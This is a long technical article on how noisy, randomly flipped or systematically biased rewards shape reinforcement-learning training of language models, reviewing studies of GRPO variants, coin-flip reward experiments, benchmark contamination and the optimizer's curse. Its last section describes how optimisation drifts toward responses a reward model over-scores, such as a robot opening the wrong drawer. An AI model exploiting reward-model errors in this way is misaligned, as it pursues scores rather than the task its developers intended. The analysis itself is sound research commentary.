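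The result at J = −0.1 has the predicted sign but is much larger than predicted. A slightly misleading verifier should move the policy more slowly than an informative one at J = 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown longer until they exceeded the token limit, after which the software scored them as failures and lowered J further. Shared parameters probably contributed too. The equation treats each prompt separately, but a behavior such as leaving programs unfinished makes the policy fail on every prompt at once.

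### When noise concentrates a policy and when it flattens one

Population geneticists have studied this kind of drift for about a century, using the Wright–Fisher model. The model can describe 100 beetles, half red and half green, whose color has no effect on survival. Each beetle in the next generation inherits the color of a random parent. The share of red beetles wanders up and down, and after about 140 generations on average, one color has died out. It can't come back, so the other stays at 100%, which geneticists call fixation.

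*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that training on small batches approximately follows the same mathematics, with the batch size B in place of the population size. The random change in a response's probability p has a variance proportional to p(1 − p)/B. The paper applies this to correct solutions, which all get the same reward even from a perfect verifier, so the reward contains no information about which of them is preferable. In the paper's model, GRPO on average preserves the ratios between these solutions' probabilities, but sampling noise shifts the ratios until one solution, or a small subset, has nearly all the probability. A small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, keeps every solution's probability above zero, but most of the probability still gathers on a few.

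In Rad and colleagues' model, the same loss of variety has a different cause. The policy samples common solutions more often, so their logits rise faster, and the solution that was most common at the start comes to dominate even without noise. The flow that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyze removes this advantage by correcting for how often the policy samples each solution. The difference matters when the verifier is informative, but at J = 0 the advantage disappears from Rad and colleagues' equations too, and only the noise is left.

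How close a policy gets to fixation also depends on the form of the update. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.1, a typical update changes p by 0.0125 when p is 0.5, by 0.0027 when p is 0.9 and by 0.0001 when p is 0.99. Updates get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. The policy never quite reaches certainty, but over a very long run it spends most of its time close to it, because it moves least there.

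Noise can also make a confident policy less confident, because a probability near 1 has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose p is 0.9 and a random update is equally likely to move the logit up or down by 1. This changes p to either 0.96 or 0.77, for an average of 0.86.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, calculate this effect for a choice between two actions. The average change in p per update is

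α p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2p) m

where α is the learning rate, r₁ and r₂ are the actions' mean rewards, and m measures the spread of the rewards around the baseline. The first term is selection and moves the policy towards the better action. The second is the correction for noise, which they compare to mutation in genetics. It always points towards p = 0.5, and because it contains α², doubling the learning rate quadruples it while only doubling selection.

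With mean rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of zero and a learning rate of 0.01, the two terms balance at p = 0.995 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and at p = 0.84 if it is 9. When the mean rewards are equal, selection vanishes and only the noise terms remain. In the small-step approximation, these do not cause fixation, and over a long enough run the policy is equally likely to be at any value of p.

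Fabbricatore and Palyulin derived this for the natural policy gradient, a method that takes larger steps on rare actions. With the ordinary gradient, the correction is multiplied by [p(1 − p)]², which makes it about 120 times smaller at p = 0.9. Their result therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its likely size in a language model.

Whether noise concentrates or flattens a policy depends partly on how confident the policy already is. With two responses, random changes in the logit lower the entropy on average if the more probable response is below about 82%, and raise it above that. It also depends on whether we look at one run or the average of many. If we start many copies of the ordinary-gradient policy at p = 0.9 and train them on coin-flip rewards for long enough, their average p falls towards 0.5, even though most individual copies end up near 0 or 1.

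A KL penalty limits drift by pulling the policy back toward the reference model. In the two-response example, with a reference model at p = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the standard deviation of z settles at about 0.32, and p typically stays between 0.42 and 0.58 however long training lasts. With β = 0.04, the value that *DeepSeekMath* used, the standard deviation settles at about 1.5. This is no smaller than after 1,000 updates without a penalty, but it stops growing. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the equilibrium at J = 0 is the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy from producing only wrong answers when J is negative, but it also prevents perfect accuracy when J is positive.

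### Near-ties and the division that enlarges them

Near-ties contain almost no information, but unlike coin flips they needn't produce much noise either, as long as the algorithm doesn't enlarge the gaps.

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is extremely slow when a reward model gives the policy's responses scores with little variance. The gradient equals the covariance between the reward and ∇ log π(y). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so when the rewards barely vary, the gradient is close to zero. This applies even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and the paper shows that a policy can learn more slowly from such a model than from a less accurate one that spreads the scores further apart. Where the reward model is guessing, slow learning helps, because the policy stays close to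 where it started.

GRPO removes this protection because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 2.001, 2.000, 2.000 and 1.999 produce the same advantages as 3, 2, 2 and 1. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this offers little protection unless the gaps are even smaller. With a constant of 0.0001, the largest advantage in the first group falls only from 1.41 to 1.24.

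The enlargement is useful if the first answer scores higher because it is slightly better. If the gap is noise, the prompt produces a random update as strong as the informative update from a prompt with clear differences. This can easily happen when a question has several equally good answers. A perfect reward model would give them identical scores and so produce no update, but a judge whose scores vary slightly at random produces a full-sized update each time the question comes up. If an ordinary reward model's tiny gaps are arbitrary, they push the policy in the same direction each time the same responses come up.

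Yes-or-no verifiers have a version of the same problem. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, but the verifier wrongly rejects one. With correct verdicts, the group would have contributed nothing. With this single error, GRPO gives the rejected response an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If four responses had passed and four had failed, every advantage would have been +1 or −1. GRPO therefore reacts most strongly when one verdict differs from all the others, as happens when the verifier makes a single error on a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

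*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that drops a correction for response length and subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The near-tied scores then give advantages of 0.001, 0, 0 and −0.001, a thousand times smaller than those for scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The wrongly rejected response gets −0.875 instead of −2.65. But learning is slow again wherever small gaps are meaningful.

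Removing the division helps most when near-ties share a batch with prompts that have clear differences. Most training uses a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. If every prompt produced only tiny score gaps, Adam would scale the resulting small updates back up.

Dr. GRPO shows little sign of being more robust than GRPO to random flips of yes-or-no rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with both algorithms on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With error rates of 10% and 20%, flips lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for Dr. GRPO and 2.7 for GRPO. The comparison is loose, because the higher rate applied to false negatives in one case and false positives in the other, and each figure comes from a single run. But Dr. GRPO's main advantage concerns small gaps between continuous scores, which don't arise when every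 reward is 0 or 1.

### How much random error training survives

Several groups have flipped correct verdicts at random and reached conflicting conclusions about how much of this training can tolerate.

The most encouraging result comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for whole questions at a time. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, the policy didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slower learning at worst.

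Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how the flips are grouped. They trained two models with eight to nine billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of passed tests as the reward. In one condition, they flipped all test results for a whole group of responses with 10% probability. In another, they made this decision separately for each response. In two further conditions, they flipped the result of one test, either for the whole group or for a single response. They drew new flips every time training returned to a problem.

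Without flips, Qwen3 8B passed at most 90.0% of validation tests. Group-level flips reduced this best score to 89.1% or 89.3%, and response-level flips reduced it to 86.4% or 85.4%. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern, losing 0.5 to 1.4 points with group-level flips and 3.0 to 3.9 points with response-level flips. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because some conditions had only one or two runs and there were 90 validation problems.

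Plesner and colleagues raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, performance fell by less than 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and by 2.0 points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the small average losses don't establish a safe flip rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses, ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with Dr. GRPO, and flipped the reward for each response independently. They made ten passes through the data, with groups of five responses. The table shows some of their results alongside the others, listing the false positive rate first and the false negative rate second.

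| Experiment | One flip affects | Error rates | J | Clean score | Score with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole question | 40%, 40% | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, Python | Whole group | 10%, 10% | 0.8 | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, Python | One response | 10%, 10% | 0.8 | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | One response | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
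| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | One response | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, MATH | One response | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | One response | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |

J doesn't determine the loss. The last two rows have the same error rates and the same benchmark, but one model lost 27 points and the other almost nothing.

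### Why the estimates differ

The effect of flipped rewards depends partly on how the flips are grouped. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so flipping 20% of groups leaves it at 60% of its clean value. Flipping the rewards of individual responses preserves a similar share of the average reward signal, but it also creates differences between rewards that were equal.

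Whether rewards flip together or independently matters most once the policy is good. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. Flipping the whole group makes every reward zero, so under GRPO the group still produces no update. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one changes, and the group then produces an update based entirely on noise. A policy that passes 90% of tests will produce many all-correct groups.

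Plesner and colleagues give another example of how the grouping of errors matters at fixed error rates. Suppose the verifier has a 20% chance of reversing all its verdicts in a group. One group in five then pushes the policy the wrong way. Now suppose the verdicts on correct responses and those on incorrect responses are reversed independently, each with a 20% chance. If only one set is reversed, every response in the group gets the same yes-or-no reward and there is no update. The push is now right in 64% of groups, absent in 32% and wrong in 4%. The error rates and the average push are the same in both cases, but the variance of the advantages is half as large in the second.

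The training setup also differed, because El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping from their main experiments, so nothing limited how far one noisy batch could move the probabilities. In a separate test of 50 steps with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy at error rates of 10% and 20% was 51.3% without clipping, 57.0% with standard PPO clipping and 50.3% with tighter clipping. The test included only noisy rewards, so the gain from standard clipping may reflect a general benefit rather than protection against noise.

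Gupta and Joshi also point to the KL penalty in these experiments, since random errors lower the accuracy at which a penalized policy settles. But with a coefficient β as small as 0.01, the penalty can't explain much of the shortfall. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e raised to the power J/β. At J = 0.1 this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. On a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, accuracy would settle at 99.96%. The policies fell tens of points short of that, so they were probably still far from where they would settle. More likely causes are the limited number of steps, small groups and unclipped updates.

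Some of the tolerance in the other studies may come from information that the flips left intact. Plesner and colleagues gave a fixed penalty of −0.25 to responses without a properly marked block of code and never flipped it, so the policy could still learn to produce the block even at a 50% flip rate. Many early responses ran out of tokens before finishing, so part of the rise from 48.7% to 90% probably came from better formatting. The starting score of 4.82% in Lv and colleagues' experiment is also suspiciously low for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning to format answers so the checker could read them.

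A large gain from clean training also makes noise look less harmful. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, lowering J from 1 to 0.7 reduced performance by 2.2 points, more than a quarter of the gain from clean training. Plesner and colleagues' Qwen model lost 3.6 points to response-level flips, but that was only 9% of its gain. Conversely, the tiny loss for Llama-3.2-3B may only mean that training had little to add to that model.

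Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the most pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but they studied a different kind of error. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with measurable losses already at 20 to 30%, and they found no safe threshold. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake each time the problem comes up in training, so these errors don't average out.

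## Experiments that train language models on coin-flip rewards

A verifier that reverses 40% of its verdicts still gives the policy some information about which answers are correct. Several groups have gone further and replaced the entire reward with a coin flip. The expected policy gradient is then zero, so accuracy averaged over many runs should stay roughly flat. One of the first such experiments produced a large gain instead, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

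### A gain of 21 points

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They sampled 16 responses per problem and gave each one a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

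The probability of reward had little effect on the accuracy gain. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points when only one response in 1,000 received a reward, though at a different speed. At that rate, more than 98% of groups get no reward and produce no update, but in the others GRPO gives the single rewarded response an advantage of +3.87.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Rad and colleagues' smaller Qwen model also gained almost nothing at J = 0.

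Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards changed the Qwen model's style of reasoning. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and wrote the output itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the gain. When the experimenters made every answer begin with a sentence saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 percentage points without any training.

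Writing more code doesn't help every model. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without. The instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code before training, so training had no code-writing to reinforce. These differences explain why more code would help one model and not another, but not why coin-flip rewards would make code more common.

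### Clipping as a source of direction

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. Their setup made eight updates from each batch of responses, and clipping can take effect from the second update on. Once a token's probability is 20% higher than when the model wrote the batch, clipping blocks pushes that would raise it further but allows those that would lower it. Once the probability is 20% lower, clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases. With random rewards, the pushes within these limits average out, while those allowed beyond them pull the token back towards its old probability.

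This pull is weaker on tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pulls it back down when it rises, but it is still pulled up if it falls below 0.68. Over many updates, likely tokens should therefore become more likely, and so should the habits they are part of, such as writing code.

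Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping causes the gain from coin-flip rewards by disabling it in three ways, and none reliably reproduced the gain. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. But two of the methods also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third removed clipping from the code, and its results varied widely between random seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

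Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the MATH dataset with GRPO and with RLOO and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true policy gradient more closely. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, while under GRPO it rose with one random seed and fell with another. RLOO and REBEL did improve accuracy when the rewards were correct. In a simple choice between two equally good actions, GRPO came to favor the one that was initially more likely, while the standard policy gradient did not.

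Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. Clipping can push the model in a particular direction, but normalization alone can't, since it leaves the expected gradient at zero. However, a bias towards likely responses should have much the same effect with every seed, and one of the GRPO runs got worse. Noise must therefore have mattered at least as much as any bias in those runs.

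In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping has too little effect to explain the gain. In their runs with Shao and colleagues' settings, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This bound doesn't settle the question, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. By the same arithmetic as for a verifier with a small positive J, a consistent push one-seventeenth as large as the noise would overtake it after about 17², or 290, updates, which is fewer than a typical run makes.

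Clipping may contribute to the gains from coin-flip rewards in some setups, but it isn't necessary for them. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of 55 runs in which no token ever left the clipping range, and some of those runs still made gains.

In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits the earlier two-response example, where random updates raise the entropy of an already confident policy. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in some where it fell, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains.

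Clipping also protected training from oversized updates. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, its gains were comparable to those of the unclipped Qwen runs. Coin-flip rewards can therefore destroy a policy if individual updates are large enough, even though the rewards don't favor bad answers.

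### Memorized problems and low starting scores

The gain could also be an artifact of the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included MATH-500, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of them, despite seeing only the incomplete text. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly.

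In one example, the prompt ended after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. This is hard to explain without memorization.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and their small gains on five-step problems gradually disappeared as the number of steps rose to ten. The Qwen model could complete 20% of the 2024 AIME competition problems when given the first 60% of each, but none of the 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while on AIME 2025 every reward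 except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in which training on spurious rewards appears to switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. For these tests, the paper treats problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. The model could have improved on some of them for another reason, such as better formatting.

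Contamination doesn't explain why the model needed training to produce answers it had memorized, but the format of the prompts may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when each question came inside a chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. Training with random rewards mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score the untrained model could reach without the template.

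Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that several papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues', measured gains from starting scores that were too low. Evidence from Shao's own team strongly supports this. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report a prompt that, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

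A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a better test setup might raise scores equally before and after training, leaving the gain intact. The critics agreed that ideally someone should re-evaluate all the models in the same way. Shao and colleagues report that their results hold under different prompts, although the starting score varies a lot. In February 2026, they nevertheless added a caution to the abstract, where they now describe large gains from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

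Contamination and poor prompts probably account for much of the 21 points. They can't fully explain gains under random rewards, because Mao and colleagues found such gains on newly generated problems. Contamination also doesn't guarantee a gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was pretrained on the same data as the larger model but didn't make similar gains in Chen and colleagues' runs.

### The model's initial strength

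Chen and colleagues think that the gain depends on how good the model already is. In a group of G responses, n of them correct, correct rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Coin flips give them zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference damage. In a group of 16, it is 4 if eight responses are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less when coin flips replace correct rewards, and its accuracy should fluctuate less.

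The formula is symmetrical, however, so a model with only two correct responses out of 16 also has damage of 1.75. More importantly, damage measures how far coin flips fall short of correct rewards, so a small value can explain why coin flips do little harm to a strong model, but not why the model improves.

The experiments show a connection between a model's strength and how it responds to random rewards. When Chen and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the much harder problems from past AIME exams, its accuracy resembled a random walk, and it had made little meaningful progress after 20 passes through the data. The stronger QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved steadily in the early passes. These runs can't separate two possible reasons for the difference: strong and weak models write different responses, and they may also change differently when trained on the same ones.

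### Identical responses and identical coin flips

Mao and colleagues separated the two using OLMo 2, a model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to arithmetic word problems, and a coin flip determined each response's reward. They then trained each checkpoint separately on each set of responses, with the same rewards, for 500 updates. They repeated each combination 16 times and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

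The table gives the mean gain and the best final score. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the mean gain without the best run.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain, all 16 runs | Mean gain, other 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
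| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

The run that reached 80.0% is unrepresentative. It accounts for over 90% of the mean gain in its row, and the other 15 runs barely moved on average. With only the earlier checkpoint's responses, the evidence for a difference between the two checkpoints would depend on one run. With the later checkpoint's responses, it doesn't, because the later checkpoint gains 11.7 points without its best run and the earlier one gains 2.3.

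The two checkpoints received rewards for the same correct and incorrect responses, so the quality of the responses can't explain this difference. Something about the later checkpoint made it react differently to the same updates. Mid-training had included material similar to GSM8K, so familiarity with this type of problem is an obvious possible explanation. This familiarity wouldn't mean the model had memorized the answers, since Mao and colleagues generated the problems from templates.

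### Random text with and without an instruction

The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues started with a checkpoint saved 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, they randomized the entire prompt. They ran each condition 32 times with coin-flip rewards and tested every run on real problems.

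With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. Without it, every score recorded in all 32 runs lay between 14.5% and 23%. The best of 32 runs is weak evidence about a typical run, but the contrast in range is still large. By one measure, the weights changed slightly more in the runs without the instruction. Random updates evidently had little effect on arithmetic unless the prompt got the network to attempt something like arithmetic.

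Mao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Clay and colleagues with meaningful prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical. With general chat prompts, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, another competition benchmark.

The content of the instruction suggests that the successful runs may have learned to reach an answer sooner. That alone could raise a model's score, because both training and testing cut responses off at 96 tokens. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism might be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already find.

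### How the response to random rewards changes during pretraining

Mao and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2, this time letting each model write its own responses. For each checkpoint, they did four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards. They describe three stages.

The model is "dormant" early in pretraining. After 34 billion tokens, the mean gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. By the end of pretraining, the model is "receptive", with a mean gain of 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards can also produce large gains, averaging 26.8 points at the first mid-training checkpoint.

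Four of the eight runs account for the mean gain of 26.8 points. They rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between a loss of about six points and a gain of three or four.

The third stage is also less stable than its name implies. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Mao and colleagues' charts of the stages emphasize the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the pattern look more regular. Choosing the best run also reintroduces the correct answers, because someone has to grade the runs to find it. The paper shows that a choice among eight runs can supply at most three bits about the correct answers, but even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent policy and a useless one.

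The random rewards may not have been the only influence on these runs. Mao and colleagues added a small term meant to keep the policy near the reference model, and used it only with random rewards. They point out that its gradient is not that of a true KL penalty. The term lowers the probability of the tokens the policy sampled, and this effect may not average out to zero, because sampling excluded the least likely tokens. The term could therefore push the policy in a consistent direction, even though it doesn't depend on whether answers are correct.

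### How drift can raise average accuracy

Mao and colleagues used four responses to a single prompt for each update, while Shao and colleagues used 128 responses. Averaging over fewer responses leaves more noise, which helps explain why runs from the same checkpoint ended so far apart. Noise can also shift average behavior, even when the average gradient is zero. Mao and colleagues show that this shift depends on the model and the prompts and can be good or bad.

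Mao and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and this may have added to the effect. Suppose a model solves problems step by step with probability 0.4 and guesses immediately with probability 0.6, and only the first approach gives correct answers. If greedy decoding always follows the more likely approach, accuracy starts at zero. Now suppose drift raises the probability of working step by step to 0.6 in half of the runs and lowers it to 0.2 in the other half. The average probability is still 0.4, but half of the runs now get everything right, so mean accuracy rises to 50%.

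If the probability of working step by step had started at 0.6, the same amount of drift would have cut mean accuracy from 100% to 50%. This explanation would fit both the split between very successful and unsuccessful runs and the change of sign between neighboring checkpoints, but Mao and colleagues didn't test it. Drift is therefore most likely to look like learning when a model already has a better approach that it uses slightly too rarely, and when the training prompts elicit that approach.

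## Fixed errors: how selection finds the responses that are scored too high

Unlike coin-flip errors, which tend to cancel, the errors of an ordinary reward model are fixed. If the model scores a bad response two points too high, it will do so every time the policy writes that response, and training will act on those two points as reliably as on real quality. The error needn't follow a rule that a person could state, such as a preference for long answers. An error on a single response is enough to do harm if the policy sometimes produces that response.

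### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the three errors averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

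The curse weakens when the real differences are large compared with the errors. If the true values lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they lie three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation mistake in the original paper had put the disappointment in the one-unit case at 0.22.

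More candidates make the curse worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the best of n items with a single evaluator, which is what best-of-n selection does. If all the responses are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula implies that the winner's score is too high by 1.5 on average for n = 10, 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. The curse depends on the variance of the whole error, including the part that stays the same from call to call, so scoring everything again and averaging doesn't remove it.

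Selection can inflate a measurement even with only one candidate, if the developer can reject that candidate. Suppose a change makes a system one unit worse, and a test measures its effect with a standard error of 1. The developer keeps the change only if it measures as an improvement, which happens 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53 on average, so an accepted change looks 0.53 better on average when it is 1 worse.

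If responses also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. For independent, normally distributed quality and error, the expected quality of a response is its score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance and both averages are zero. With equal variances, half of a high score is real. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 100 responses scores 3.5 on average and has a true quality of 1.8. That is disappointing, but still much better than an average response, and choosing from 1,000 would be better again. Errors of the same size everywhere therefore make the proxy reward overstate progress without making the true reward fall.

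### When the guessing region wins

The result of selection changes if the errors are concentrated in one part of the responses. Suppose that for 90% of the policy's responses to a prompt, the score equals the true quality, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the other 10%, true quality also averages 0, but the score is pure noise, fixed for each response, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the effect of keeping only the highest-scoring responses, first with this noise and then with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5.

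| Responses kept | Share from noisy part (noise 2) | Mean score (noise 2) | Mean true quality (noise 2) | Share from noisy part (noise 0.5) | Mean true quality (noise 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 25% | 2.0 | 1.39 | 0.7% | 1.70 |
| Top 1% | 79% | 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.002% | 2.63 |
| Top 0.1% | 99.8% | 5.3 | 0.01 | Almost none | 3.34 |

With the wider noise, a response needs a score of about 2.83 to reach the top 1%. Only 0.24% of the well-judged responses score that high, compared with 7.9% of the noisy ones. There are nine times as many well-judged responses as noisy ones, but the noisy ones reach that score 33 times as often. True quality peaks at about 1.42, when we keep the top 7%. As selection gets stricter, quality falls back to where it started while the score keeps rising. With the narrower noise, noisy responses almost never score high enough,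 so selection filters them out and quality keeps improving.

If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, like the well-judged scores, 10% of the selected responses would come from the noisy part, however strong the selection, and quality would be 90% of what it would be with perfect scores.

Accuracy barely reflects this difference. Within the noisy part, pairwise accuracy is 50% in every version. If true quality varies as much there as elsewhere, overall accuracy is 92% with the wide noise and 94% with the narrow noise. Whether the policy moves toward the region where the reward model is guessing depends mainly on how widely scores there are spread compared with scores elsewhere.

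Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty puts 98% of its probability on the noisy 10% of responses if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and 2.4% if the standard deviation is 0.5.

The average score matters too. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation s, the penalty's solution multiplies a region's total probability, before rescaling, by

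e^(μ/β + s²/(2β²))

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference model and the first term dominates, so a region with a low average score shrinks. As β gets smaller, the spread of the scores dominates instead. If we lower the average of the wide noise in the example to −1, the noisy part loses probability when β is above 1.5 and gains it when β is below 1.5. A developer who tested only policies trained with a large β would see the region where the reward model is guessing shrink.

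In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that judged camera images. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above average, and training made both more common. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

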